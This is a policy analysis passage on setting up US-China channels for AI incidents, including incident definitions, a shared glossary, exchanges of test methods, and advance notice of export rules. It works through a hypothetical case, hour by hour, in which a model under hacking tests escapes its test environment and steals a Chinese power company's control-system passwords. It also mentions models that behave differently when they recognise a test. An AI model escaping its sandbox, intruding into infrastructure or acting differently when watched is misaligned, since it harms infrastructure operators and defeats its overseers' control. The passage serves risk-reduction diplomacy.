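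They define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This would exclude most of what has happened so far. It probably wouldn't cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, or a June case described by EconoTimes in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A high threshold prevents many trivial alerts, but it could leave the channel idle for years. The routine exchanges would therefore have to cover these smaller cases.

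AI incidents can't have a threshold like Stockholm's, because nothing about them is as easy to count as troops. Secrecy would also complicate a threshold based on what a model can do, since the United States is developing a classified benchmark to decide which models its June 2026 order covers. Thresholds based on harm would be easier to agree on. For example, each side could report any unauthorised entry by one of its developers' models into a power, water, hospital or financial system in the other country.

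Bessent expects each government to report incidents involving its own models, but it isn't always clear which government should report an incident. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese model that anyone can download to carry out an attack, Beijing may know no more about it than Washington does. Karson and Koh also admit that neither country has a good domestic system for reporting AI incidents. Without one, a government may not hear from its own companies about incidents it is expected to report.

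### Other measures for AI talks

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would define incidents, exchange information, handle notices and review each case afterwards. Their model is the 1998 maritime agreement, which already works between the United States and China, though its interruptions show that it needs a firmer schedule.

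A shared glossary would be the easiest measure to agree on. The five recognised nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, and China led the work. Karson and Koh list several classifications of AI incidents that could be a starting point, including the OECD's, and Asia Society suggests China's framework of September 2025, which grades risks by severity. A glossary is needed because the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, while most researchers mean AI far beyond human ability. A Chinese duty officer who received an alert about a "super intelligence incident" might reasonably think it involved a far more capable system than it did.

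Exchanging methods for testing models would be more useful but riskier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has produced results on extreme risks that Jack Clark of Anthropic found similar to his company's. At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan suggested working on how to detect models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models can't escape (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Both countries need these methods for their own safety, and neither method would help much with an attack. Tests of hacking ability are less suitable to share, because a good test can also be used to train a model to hack.

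Two research papers from 2025 tried to identify subjects that suit talks between rivals. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries. It found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on what users should know about a system. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden order that was one of the main American sources. Twice as many were Chinese as American. A bigger limitation is that agreement on a subject doesn't make it useful in a crisis. What users are told about a chatbot is unlikely to matter when two governments suspect each other of sabotage.

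In the other paper, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues start from the dangers of cooperating. They consider whether joint work on a safety topic would improve dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm, and they find research on verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation. An incident form is a protocol in this sense, so both approaches support starting with the channel.

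Advance notice of new export rules would address the rule dispute directly. In the autumn of 2023 the Biden administration told Beijing to expect tighter chip rules in October. Beijing objected when the rules came, but the leaders still met in California in November. The notice can't be as long as Stockholm's 42 days, because Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile. Even a day's warning, with an explanation that the rule wasn't a response to something China had done, could prevent a misreading that starts a series of retaliations. The 2026 AI dialogue is poorly suited to such notices because Bessent kept chip controls out of it. So is the Board of Trade that the two governments opened in September, because its tariff cuts mostly concern goods that neither side considers sensitive.

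| Measure | Narrow subject? | Specialists able to act? | Fixed calendar? | Useful to each side? | Hard to use as a bargaining chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, if limited to accidents | Not yet named | None announced | Yes | Only if both fear accidents equally |
| Shared glossary | Yes | Easy to find | Needs only a few meetings | Somewhat | Yes, because its loss would hurt nobody much |
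| Exchange of test methods | Yes, if it leaves out hacking | Expertise and authority are in different places | Could follow the dialogue | Yes | Partly, since the stronger side has more to withhold |
| Notice of export rules | Yes | Yes, the commerce ministries | No, rules have no schedule | Mostly to the side facing the new rule | No |

### An escaped model, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can break into computers. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, gets onto the internet and enters the office network of a Chinese power company, which it treats as part of the exercise. The table compares how the hours after the escape might go badly today with how they might go if procedures were in place.

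| Hour | No agreed procedures | Agreed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | The model reaches the power company at hour 4 and copies passwords for its control system. The developer notices strange traffic and stops the model at hour 9. | The same |
| 10 | Chinese engineers find the intrusion and trace it to an American company. The developer's lawyers discuss whether to tell anyone. | Chinese engineers make the same discovery. The developer tells CAISI, as the law now requires. |
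| 12 | Beijing asks the American embassy, which knows nothing about it and says so. | An American duty officer sends a standard notice with the times, the addresses used, two other victims in China and confirmation that the model has stopped. |
| 14 | Chinese security officials conclude that the embassy is lying. | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and alerts the other two victims. |
| 20 | Seeing the stolen passwords, the officials suspect preparation for sabotage and put cyber units on alert. | The power company changes its passwords. Beijing asks whether any copy of the model is still running. |
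| 30 | Chinese hackers enter American power companies to be ready to reply. The Americans detect them and don't know why they are there. | A second notice answers the question. |
| 58 | If Beijing accepted a call that Washington requested at hour 10, the defence ministers could now speak. | Technical staff from both sides arrange to go through the logs. |

The procedures do not affect the first nine hours. Lawfare describes an AI hotline as a second layer of defence, for use after prevention has failed, and the example fits that description. The left-hand column is close to a worst case, since most such episodes would end with a protest.

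A quick notice that names victims Chinese officials hadn't discovered could reassure Beijing more than logs. In the earlier example of a Chinese port, the logs cut suspicion of a deliberate attack from 75% to 33%. An attacker would be unlikely to reveal two undiscovered victims, because it would lose access to both. Such a notice might therefore be twelve times as likely after an accident as after an attack, which would cut the same 75% to 20%. If the notice comes only after Beijing has made a public accusation, and names no new victims, a guilty government would have almost as much reason to send it as an innocent one. If it is one and a half times as likely after an accident, suspicion falls only to 67%.

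The right-hand column depends on a reporting law, a duty officer on each side and a common form, none of which the governments have announced. It also assumes that the developer can stop the model. If a Chinese model with published weights escaped and copied itself to computers around the world, a notice could still warn other countries, but the sender couldn't promise that the danger was over.

### Secrets, cover and leverage

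Safety talks could reveal sensitive information about AI models. For example, a notice that a model broke out of its test environment reveals that the company has a model able to do this, and roughly how. Some Chinese researchers say they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily see this as an attempt to get American technology.

The measures above don't need that kind of access. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues for testing AI used in nuclear and military decisions, but explicitly leaves out model weights, source code and classified data. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher at the October discussion, would begin with "selective sharing", including talks about incidents that are already public. The victim of an intrusion could also see much of what an incident notice contains, because the traces are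 on its own computers. According to Winkler, the leader of the first American delegation under the 1972 agreement told his officers to take no interest in Soviet secrets, even if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers.

Talks could also make a rival look responsible while it carries on as before. Pedrozo opposed an incidents agreement with China partly for this reason. He argued that the agreement would treat the Chinese navy as the American navy's equal and help it win a bigger budget, but would not bind the fishing boats and coastguard ships that did most of the harassing. A government could likewise sign an AI agreement that leaves out private developers or hackers.

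The objection is strong against broad declarations, such as the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, because nobody can check whether a government is keeping them. It is weaker against a notice, because the other side can see whether it has arrived and compare it with its own logs. An agreement that limits no capability also gives neither side a reason to relax its defences, so cheating would gain less. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. Notices of accidents could begin to supply some of that data.

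The remaining objection is that both governments would lose leverage. If Washington promised to keep AI talks going whatever happened, it could no longer threaten to suspend them over distillation or Taiwan, and Beijing would also give up the threat of suspension. This would be a real loss for a government that thinks its rival fears AI accidents more than it does. China's reasoning about surveillance ships could also apply to AI talks. A government that wants a rival's developers to slow down may prefer that accidents remain frightening, since a reliable channel makes racing safer.

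This reasoning worked for China at sea because the Americans were running most of the risk. With AI, both countries risk accidents, because both have developers testing powerful models and networks that a runaway model could enter. Threatening to stop talks has also achieved little. China's suspensions of 2022 did not stop American arms sales to Taiwan, and the United States would have done little to protect Afghans by staying away from Moscow in 1980.

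Insulation can't be complete. Chan says that Chinese officials need approval from the top before they will engage in a dialogue, so the leaders will always be able to end it. But they can hand the daily work to specialists and fix the dates in advance. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

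Governments can show anger without ending talks. In 1980 the American delegation went to Moscow but refused the lavish trips outside the capital that earlier visits had included. In 1982 the defence secretary again ruled out overnight travel. This annoyed the Soviet officers, but the reviews continued.
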